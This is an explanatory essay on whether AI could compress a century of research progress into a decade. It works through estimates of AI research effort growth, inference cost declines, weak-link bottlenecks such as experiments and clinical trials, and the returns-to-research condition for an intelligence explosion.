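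That conclusion is partly built into the equations. In all three models, AI works by making human researchers more effective, so without human researchers there would be no new ideas, however good the AI. Almeida and colleagues left out AI that could replace researchers entirely because, in January 2024, they considered it science fiction. Their simulations are therefore evidence about AI as a research tool, but they don't test the case where the number of AI researchers grows with computing power.

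## How fast is the supply of AI cognitive labour growing?

If AI can fully substitute for researchers, the growth of ideas eventually depends on how fast AI research effort grows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They think once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than a decade.

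### Cheaper models and more computing

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate combines two trends. One is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about 4 cents per million. The price fell 500-fold in under three years, which they describe as roughly tenfold a year.

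The other trend is growth in the computing power available for running models, which they put at 2.5-fold a year. They infer this mainly from the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and from the revenue of AI companies, which had grown two- to threefold.

If each copy of a model needs a tenth as much computing, and there is 2.5 times as much computing, companies can run 25 times as many copies. This raises AI research effort 25-fold only if the copies can do research and research keeps the same share of computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore apply the figure to the period after AI research effort has caught up with human effort, which they expect to happen within two decades. They consider 25-fold an underestimate because developers could also use the gains to make each model more capable.

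They also claim that AI cognitive labour is growing at least 600 times faster than human cognitive labour. This figure comes from dividing AI's annual growth of 2,400 per cent, a 25-fold increase, by human growth of 4 per cent. But the ratio depends on the period over which growth is measured. Over a month, AI effort would grow by about 31 per cent and human effort by 0.33 per cent, a ratio of 94. Over a decade, the ratio would be in the hundreds of trillions. Comparing doubling times avoids this problem. At these rates, human effort doubles in nearly 18 years and AI effort in about 11 weeks, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast.

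### Why total effort would change suddenly

The table assumes that AI now supplies 1 per cent as much research effort as people do and that both trends continue. It sets human effort at 100 in the starting year.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 96 | 0.04 | 96 | 4% |
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | 5% |
| After 1 year | 104 | 25 | 129 | 28% |
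| After 2 years | 108 | 625 | 733 | 468% |
| After 3 years | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | about 2,000% |

AI effort grows at the same rate throughout. At first, AI is such a small part of total research effort that its growth barely affects the total, but by the second year AI is most of the total, which grows more than fivefold. Someone who tracked only the total would have almost no warning of this increase.

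When AI catches up with human effort depends much more on its growth rate than on its starting share. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, it goes from 1 per cent of human effort to parity in about 17 months, and starting from 0.01 per cent would add only about another 17 months. At 2.5-fold a year, going from 1 per cent to parity takes more than five years.

We can add AI and human effort together like this only if AI can do all of the thinking in research. Otherwise total effort grows more slowly than the table implies.

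### Fitting a century of progress into a decade

How fast would research effort have to grow to produce a century's progress in ten years? The answer is simplest when λ is 1 (no duplicated work), because progress then depends only on the total amount of research, however quickly people do it. (In the idea production function, A to the power β rises each year by β times that year's effort.)

1. If effort starts at one unit a year and grows continuously at 4 per cent, it adds up to (e⁴ − 1)/0.04 over a century. That is about 1,340 units, or 1,340 years of research at today's level.
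2. To fit this into a decade, effort must grow at a continuous rate g for which (e^(10g) − 1)/g also equals 1,340. The solution is about 0.68, which is a rise of 98 per cent a year.
3. Effort therefore roughly doubles every year, and ends the decade about 900 times higher than it began.

The value of β makes no difference here, because the fast decade and the slow century cover the same ground.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that effort must rise at least 600-fold for ideas to grow ten times as fast for a decade. Their notes set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, so that 4 per cent annual growth in effort makes ideas grow by 1.25 per cent a year. In their calculation, effort first jumps 21.5-fold overnight, which makes ideas grow ten times as fast (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10). Effort then grows by 40 per cent a year for ten years to maintain that rate as ideas get harder to find. In total, effort rises about 620-fold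 (21.5 × 1.4^10).

Growth of 40 per cent a year is slightly too low, because it raises effort 29-fold in a decade, while growth of 4 per cent raises it 50-fold in a century. To match the century exactly, effort has to rise about 1,100-fold, including the jump. Without the jump, it has to rise even further because less of the research happens early on. The table gives the steady growth needed for different values of λ.

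| λ | Growth in effort needed each year | Increase over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | 27,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 5.6-fold | 32 million-fold |

These corrections matter little if AI effort grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Even in their conservative case, it grows fivefold a year for ten years after matching human effort, or about ten million-fold in total, because models get 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power used to run them doubles. This case assumes that developers can no longer scale up training and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. They calculate that this growth would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress in a decade, although solving their equation directly gives about 280. It would produce less than a century's worth only if λ were below about 0.3.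 They accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they don't think it would do so enough to change their conclusion.

### Is the cost of running models still falling tenfold a year?

MacAskill and Moorhouse link to a blog post by the venture capital firm a16z for the tenfold figure. In it, a16z warns that developers may have trained some models on MMLU questions. But other tests also show large price falls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

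The price of a token can be misleading, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning and so use more tokens per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science questions and competition mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They found a similar fall for software engineering, but had too little data to be sure that the cost had fallen at all.

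These falls have several causes. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year.

That threefold figure is the right one to multiply by the 2.5-fold growth in computing, which gives growth of 7.5-fold a year. Using the tenfold fall in the price of running a model instead would give 25-fold, but it would count better chips twice, because they lower the price and are already included in the growth in computing. It would also treat thinner profit margins as extra computing. The threefold estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions, so the result could be between about 4-fold and 17-fold.

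One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's notes also points to a lower figure. They argue that running costs should fall roughly in line with growth in "effective" training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms and grows at least tenfold a year. But they write in the note that halving a model's running cost by making it smaller takes about four times as much effective training compute. By that rule, a tenfold increase would cut running costs only by a factor of about three.

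More recent evidence on prices conflicts. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cost of completing tasks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the posted prices of models that handle text and code. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from a model of constant ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as much each year. Other ways of handling measurement error gave falls of 47 to 59 per cent. In Zhu's main estimate, the whole decline happened in 2025.

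Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but this doesn't contradict Epoch's estimate. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level of performance in Epoch's data. Zhu also averages over all models on sale, including those that are poor value, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest model that can do a task. A laboratory choosing a model for research would care more about the cheapest one that was good enough. However, in Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell by about 37 per cent a year, which is also far less than 13-fold.

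Computing has, if anything, grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year (*Our latest work*). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read stored data, and it often limits how quickly they can run a model.

| Assumption | Gain from cheaper models | Growth in computing | Growth in AI research effort |
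|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's trends | 10 | 2.5 | 25-fold |
| Better algorithms only | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5-fold |
| Better algorithms, computing measured by memory bandwidth | 3 | 4.1 | 12-fold |
| No further gains in efficiency | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |

The growth rate in every row exceeds the 2.2-fold a year needed for a century of progress in a decade when λ is 0.75. In the last row, growth in computing is enough even if models never become cheaper to run, but not if λ is 0.5.

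But if only computing grew, it would have to keep growing for a decade, and 2.5-fold a year compounds to nearly 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same spending would buy 35 times as much computing after a decade, so companies would have to spend about 270 times as much to reach 10,000-fold. If algorithms also keep improving, growth can stop much sooner. AI effort that grew 7.5-fold a year for three years after parity, and then stayed constant, would still produce a century's progress within the decade (with λ at 0.75). This would take about 16 times as much computing, or roughly five times the spending.

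### Do cheaper models amount to more researchers?

The 500-fold fall in the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance did not make AI research effort 500 times larger, because even a thousand copies of GPT-3.5 could not have replaced one good scientist. Lower running costs increase AI research effort only once models are good enough to do research. Price trends therefore indicate how fast that effort would grow after that point, not how much of it exists now.

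More copies may be a poor substitute for greater ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess game against "the world". Tens of thousands of people analysed the game and voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players, and Kasparov still won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to illustrate how much a smarter model could add. But it also suggests that extra copies of the same model might add less than they assume in their baseline, where doubling the number of copies doubles the research effort.

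More capable models have been expensive to run when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held cost constant, about half of the progress on science questions disappeared. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often take more steps, and better training does not seem to let a model do more of them at once. The first AI system to match a good researcher might therefore cost more to run than the researcher's salary.

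Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers evidence against this. It looked at the longest tasks that models complete at least half the time, measuring length by how long a person would take. It counted a success only if the model cost less than a set fraction of what the person would cost. Progress was just as fast with the limit set anywhere from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost, so the long tasks that models can do are apparently not very expensive for them. However, models still fail most long tasks, and they may succeed mainly on the cheap ones. We also can't infer from a cost limit what the tasks they fail would cost.

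Benchmark scores are an unreliable way to estimate AI research effort. The current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that a test of science questions does not measure whether a model can carry out a complex series of tasks. Such a test also misses knowledge that is hard to write down. Of the benchmarks behind the price index, nine could be checked, and Zhu found signs in six of them that models may have seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in prices to about 30 per cent a year, whichever way Zhu handled measurement error. We can therefore be fairly confident which model is better but not how much better it is, which we would need to know to estimate AI research effort.

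### How much computing goes to research?

Most of the figures above describe AI in general, not just AI used for research. Companies also use computing to answer customers' questions, write advertisements and train new models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "some significant fraction" of computing to go to automating research and development, but they do not estimate that fraction. Their growth rates assume that it stays constant.

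If the share of computing used for research stays constant, its size affects when AI effort catches up with human effort but not how fast AI effort grows. A share one tenth as large would delay catching up by about nine months if AI effort grows 25-fold a year, or 14 months if it grows 7.5-fold. A rising share would speed up growth for a while. For example, if research went from 1 to 50 per cent of computing over five years, this would multiply AI effort by an extra 2.2 each year. This would be a one-off gain, like the gain from the rising share of workers in research. The share could also fall if other uses of AI turned out to be more profitable.

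In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with many steps) than the United States has workers. If there were 200 million agents and 1 per cent of them did research, there would be 2 million agents doing research, compared with fewer than 10 million full-time human researchers. At 10 per cent, the agents would outnumber the humans. Their contribution would also depend on how much research each agent could do. If 100 agents contributed as much as one person, 20 million agents would add the equivalent of only 200,000 human researchers.

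## What could hold research back if thinking became abundant?

Even if AI agents became numerous and capable enough to do all the thinking that laboratories needed, laboratories would still need equipment, materials, volunteers for trials, and time to run experiments. If nothing else can replace one of these inputs, economists call it a weak link, because it limits the whole project however plentiful the other inputs become.

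The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Better engines could not have made up for a failed seal. In 1993 Michael Kremer, who also built the population model, turned this idea into a theory of production. Charles Jones applies it to AI in "A.I. and Our Economic Future". He thinks that automating intelligence may well speed up economic growth, but that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over nearly all of the weak links. Harm could come sooner, because a single broken link can be enough to cause it.

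### What unlimited thinking would be worth

Jones and Tonetti give a formula for how much output rises if some tasks become infinitely productive while the output of every other task stays the same. It needs two numbers. One is s, the share of total cost that goes on those tasks. The other is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. For σ below 1:

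**gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

The reasoning takes three steps.

1. Each task puts some drag on output, and its share of the total drag equals its share of the cost.
2. An infinitely productive task puts no drag on output, so the total drag falls to 1 − s of what it was.
3. Output equals the total drag raised to the power −σ/(1 − σ), which gives the formula.

Suppose thinking makes up half the cost of research. Unlimited thinking would then double research output if σ is 0.5, but raise it by only about 35 per cent if σ is 0.3. The same production function gives the gain from a limited increase in thinking.

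| σ | Ten times as much thinking | A thousand times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.9-fold | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | no limit |

If σ is 0.3, ten times as much thinking brings nearly all of the possible gain, so it hardly matters whether AI research effort grows 7.5-fold or 25-fold a year. The difference between those growth rates matters a great deal if σ is close to 1.

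The case where σ is 0.5 is the easiest to picture because it matches a project whose steps follow one another. In the earlier example, a computer removed 40 of the project's 100 hours, and the formula gives the same gain of two thirds, since 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.67. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole system to the speeds of its parts.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. They estimate that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. In the published version of his essay, Charles Jones assumes that cognitive labour is half of all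 inputs and gets a gain of only 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist. That implies a σ of about 0.2.

### Spending the savings on experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones considers a laboratory with a fixed budget. Once thinking costs nothing, the laboratory can spend the savings on its other inputs. If thinking used to take half the budget, the laboratory can now buy twice as much of everything else, which doubles the gain in the formula. Research output then rises fourfold with σ at 0.5, and about 2.7-fold with σ at 0.3.

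This calculation is right for one laboratory, which can buy more microscope time at the current price. It is too optimistic if every laboratory tries to do the same before manufacturers have built more microscopes. Some inputs, such as the time a tumour takes to grow, cannot be bought.

Jones works through several cases with σ at 0.5. He assumes that people now do half of all research tasks and that machines, buildings and materials account for a third of research spending, roughly their share in American statistics.

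| What changes | Rate of progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do | 2.25 |
| Only half of the machine tasks improve in this way | 1.44 |
| Machines take over all human tasks but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90 per cent of human tasks | 225 |

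The second row is the more realistic version of the first, because better AI doesn't make a telescope or a building infinitely productive. The same problem affects the last row. If half the spending on equipment, buildings and materials had to stay as it was, Jones's equations would give a gain of about 18-fold instead of 225-fold. Even if AI took over every human task, the gain could not exceed 36-fold.

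In these examples, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates that to make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks people now do, however capable it was. If it took over 60 per cent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and if it took over 80 per cent, about ten times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On Jones's figures, those geniuses could not make progress ten times as fast in a field where most of the research tasks people now do require someone to be in a laboratory.

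The answer therefore differs between fields. Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. His figures are for the initial increase. As ideas get harder to find, some of the gain fades, as it did after the overnight doubling of the research workforce.

### What past automation suggests

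Jones and Tonetti used history to estimate how quickly machines remove weak links. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines took over or when, so they considered hiring research assistants to search the literature. Instead they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up and summarises sources. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years.

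According to these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined this rate with official data on output and incomes and concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

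They then imagine that machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Further improvements to machines that did only a third of the tasks would soon have added very little, because the other two thirds would have held output back. The productivity gain from switching a task to a machine comes after the switch, as the machine improves, because firms tend to switch when the machine and the worker cost the same.

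The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57 per cent. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 134 per cent, which means productivity would have fallen without further automation. The estimates from ChatGPT matter even more. If tasks switched to machines at half the estimated rate, the machines' lead would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

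Jones and Tonetti label their drafts preliminary, and their numbers have changed between them. In January 2026 they put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across the industries they studied, and by March they had lowered this to 3 or more. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth.

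### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti then run their model forward with σ at 0.3 and β at 3. In the model, automation speeds up research, and the new ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In one projection, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like computers |
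|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, in points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Economic growth later on | 2.5 per cent by 2075 | nearly 10 per cent by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explosive growth after 2100 | infinite income by about 2060 |

In the slower projection, people in 2060 are only 13 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. Whether machines will eventually be able to do everything matters very little for the next 75 years, but a great deal in the long run. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

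The faster projection starts from growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. The projection has also changed since March, and in a version Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

Both projections have a serious limitation as evidence about research specifically. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research at the same pace as other work. If AI takes over research much sooner, neither projection describes what would happen.

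### Experiments, laboratories, trials and permission

Computing power may hold research back, at least in AI, where *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as a possible bottleneck along with human labour and data. Other sciences have limits that more computer chips would not remove.

**Experiments in sequence.** A researcher often can't choose the next experiment before seeing the result of the last. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking three months and followed by three months of analysis and planning. The project takes five years. If AI makes the analysis and planning instant, the project still takes two and a half years.

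More laboratories can shorten the wait, but the number of experiments rises steeply. If each experiment has two possible results, a team can run the first experiment and both possible second ones at the same time. It then finishes two steps in three months, using three experiments instead of two. To finish all ten steps in three months, it would need 1,023 experiments, nearly all of them unnecessary. Sometimes the experiments can't run at the same time, because the second uses something that the first one made. A corn breeder, for example, has to grow this season's plants before crossing them.

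**Laboratories and materials.** Finding a protein structure by experiment can cost $100,000. At that price, testing 10,000 suggestions from AI systems would cost $1 billion, even if the suggestions were free. A laboratory would have to choose which ones to test, so better judgement would still be valuable.

**Clinical trials.** Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. The first volunteers received it in March, a trial with about 30,000 people began in July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A perfect AI designer would have saved a few days out of eleven months. It might have saved much more time in the decades of earlier research that made the quick design possible.

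Trials of the first Covid-19 vaccines had to run until enough volunteers had caught the virus to show whether the vaccines worked, and more thinking would not have made people fall ill sooner. But vaccines usually take years to develop, and these took less than a year because governments paid companies to overlap stages and to build up production before the results were in. So some of the usual delay comes from limited funding and caution rather than biology. Trials of drugs for slowly progressing diseases are harder to speed up this way, because researchers have to wait for the untreated patients to get worse.

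**Regulation.** The US drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months and a priority application in about six. That is short compared with most trials, but the regulator's rules also determine which trials a company has to run. Even research done entirely at a desk can need permission. Benjamin Jones points out that economists who use confidential US government data need the Census Bureau's approval before they start and another review before they release their results.

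Other barriers can keep people from using research after it is finished. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars were still spreading gradually more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held races for them in the mid-2000s. EIG expects ideas to keep running into such barriers. These barriers would delay any effect on productivity but would not reduce the number of ideas.

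### Could thinking make up for the other inputs?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why these limits might not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

The first is that fields that mostly need thinking can drive overall progress. Mathematicians and programmers have little equipment to wait for. But Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck". Weak links slow some fields more than others, and the slow fields then hold back the economy, because people can't replace food, housing and medicine with software. By the formula, if σ is 0.3, infinite progress in sectors that make up a third of GDP raises total GDP by less than a fifth.

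This objection is weaker when the fast fields supply tools to the slow ones. AlphaFold, which came out of computer science, seems to have increased research on proteins whose structures were unknown, although early drug research showed no similar change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second reason is that better design and simulation can save physical inputs. A team that thinks harder about each experiment may need fewer of them, and it can simulate some first. In the formula, output is proportional to what the remaining tasks achieve, so if better design doubled what researchers learned from each experiment, it would double research output on top of the gains in the table. Estimates of σ should already include some of this effect, since human researchers also plan more carefully when experiments are expensive. But those estimates are based on the amount of planning humans do, and there is no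 evidence yet of what a thousand times as much would do.

Structural biologists did not do fewer experiments after AlphaFold was released, even though it seemed to reduce the need for them. One possible reason is that easier analysis made more experiments worth doing.

The third reason is that robots could also do laboratory work, if AI systems design good ones and factories build them in large numbers. This would remove the shortage of technicians, and the robots could work through the night. But they would not make cells divide faster or help patients recover sooner.

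### How soon will machines take over the last tasks?

Jones and Tonetti expect that people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak about the model, predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks matter for economic growth. On that view, human labour soon stops being a weak link, so σ no longer matters. The blogger expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's faster projection, and thinks that limits such as energy will then constrain growth.

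Bayesian Investor's argument rests on two claims. The first is that the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect the generality of today's AI systems. This is a reasonable complaint about any method that extrapolates from the past. The second is that progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. The research organisation METR has found that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and Bayesian Investor assumes that robots will improve similarly once engineers solve some fairly ordinary hardware problems. METR's tasks don't test this assumption, and the slow spread of self-driving cars is a reason to doubt it.

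Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model rather than its dates. He points out that nothing in it is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago.

- New ideas in the model improve every task at a set rate, but firms have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back.
- The model combines ideas about AI with all other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves.
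- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, although AI is starting to play that part in software engineering.

The first of these points is less damaging than it looks. Firms already had the same reasons to work on their bottlenecks in the past, so the measured rate of automation reflects their efforts. The other two are more serious, because they concern things that did not exist for most of the period the estimates are based on. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, but he does not offer one of his own.

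### The number that decides the dispute

Economists and AI researchers could agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

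The most important assumption for research is the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and all other inputs. By the earlier calculation, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to rise about 1,100-fold (with λ at 0.75). If thinking is half the cost and the other inputs stay fixed, the formula gives such a rise only if σ is above 0.9. If the other inputs, including laboratories, also grew tenfold during the decade, σ would still have to be almost 0.9. In a field where thinking is 90 per cent of the cost, a σ of about 0.75 would be enough even with the other inputs fixed. The date when robots take over the manual work also matters, but mainly because it changes how much of the cost is still not automated.

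Economists have much better evidence on σ for the economy than for research. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These values should be higher than σ because they include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. Computing power has grown enormously, but computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, as we would expect if σ is below 1. But a laboratory may combine its inputs quite differently from an office or a factory.

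The broadest evidence from research itself is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that σ appeared to be below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. But the study compared research done by different people, so it measures how well one researcher's contribution can make up for another's, not whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

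The estimates that do compare thinking with another input come from AI research, and they disagree. Besiroglu and colleagues found that σ between computing and researchers was close to 1 in computer vision. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that computing and labour are strong substitutes in one version of its model, but that σ is about 0 in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

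Benjamin Jones also suggests a rougher test. If σ were 1 or more, progress should have exploded in any field where productivity at some important task rose enormously. Computers now do regressions in a minute that would once have taken an economist a lifetime, yet he sees no comparable leap in how well economists understand the economy. The same goes for telescopes and microscopes, which far outperform the human eye. This is evidence against a σ of 1 or more for the tasks that machines have taken over so far. It is weaker evidence about thinking in general, because choosing the question and interpreting the result may be harder to do without than inverting a matrix, but also more useful in abundance.

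A σ of 0.9 across most of science looks unlikely on present evidence. A value around 0.5 would still allow AI to double or quadruple research output in a typical field, and raise it far more in mathematics and software.

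## Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research doesn't have to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover, so it avoids some of the limits that slow other sciences. Once AI systems can do AI research, each success also adds to the research workforce, because better software lets the same computers run more of these systems. Success in corn breeding, by contrast, gives farmers better corn but doesn't increase the number of breeders.

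*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to provide more computing power, whereas a company can use better AI software for research almost immediately.

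### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A halves the computing power each system needs.

1. The growth rate of A is R^λ × A^(−β), as in any other field.
2. R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.
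3. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A rises if λ is greater than β.

Economists usually state this condition in terms of r, the returns to research effort, which is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If λ is 1, r is one third for the US economy, where β is 3, and 5 for computer chips, where β is 0.2.

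More directly, r is also the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, which the table compares with those for the economy and chips.

| What improved | r |
|---|---|
| US economy (β = 3) | 0.3 |
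| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| Computer chips (β = 0.2) | 5 |

Most of the software estimates are close enough to 1 that a modest error could reverse the conclusion. The figure for chips isn't quite comparable, because it counts all research spending, while better AI software supplies only the thinking. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that if thinking makes up 60 per cent of chip research, the relevant r falls from about 5 to about 3.

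### Estimating r from papers and payrolls

The most relevant estimates are for AI itself. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of papers published each year to estimate research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They combined these counts with existing estimates of how fast software in each subfield became more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, the highest being for language models.

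The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both include values at which progress would slow down.

Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. Language models commonly use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision, but the papers behind them don't count as language research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

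They therefore tried a second method, using data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research costs, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year, which puts r at about 0.95. This estimate is probably too low because OpenAI also uses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly.

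The answer depends heavily on how fast software has improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, and estimates as high as 10-fold. The same calculation gives an r of 0.8 at 2.5-fold and 2 at 10-fold.

Chan and colleagues raise two further problems. The condition depends on how much computing power a model needs to run, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can have, but the estimates measure how much developers need to train a model. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they don't. With a fixed stock of computers,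 r could therefore be lower than the historical figures suggest. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI did all AI research and nothing else interfered. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

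1. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency raises it by about 31 per cent.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double.
3. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

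By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

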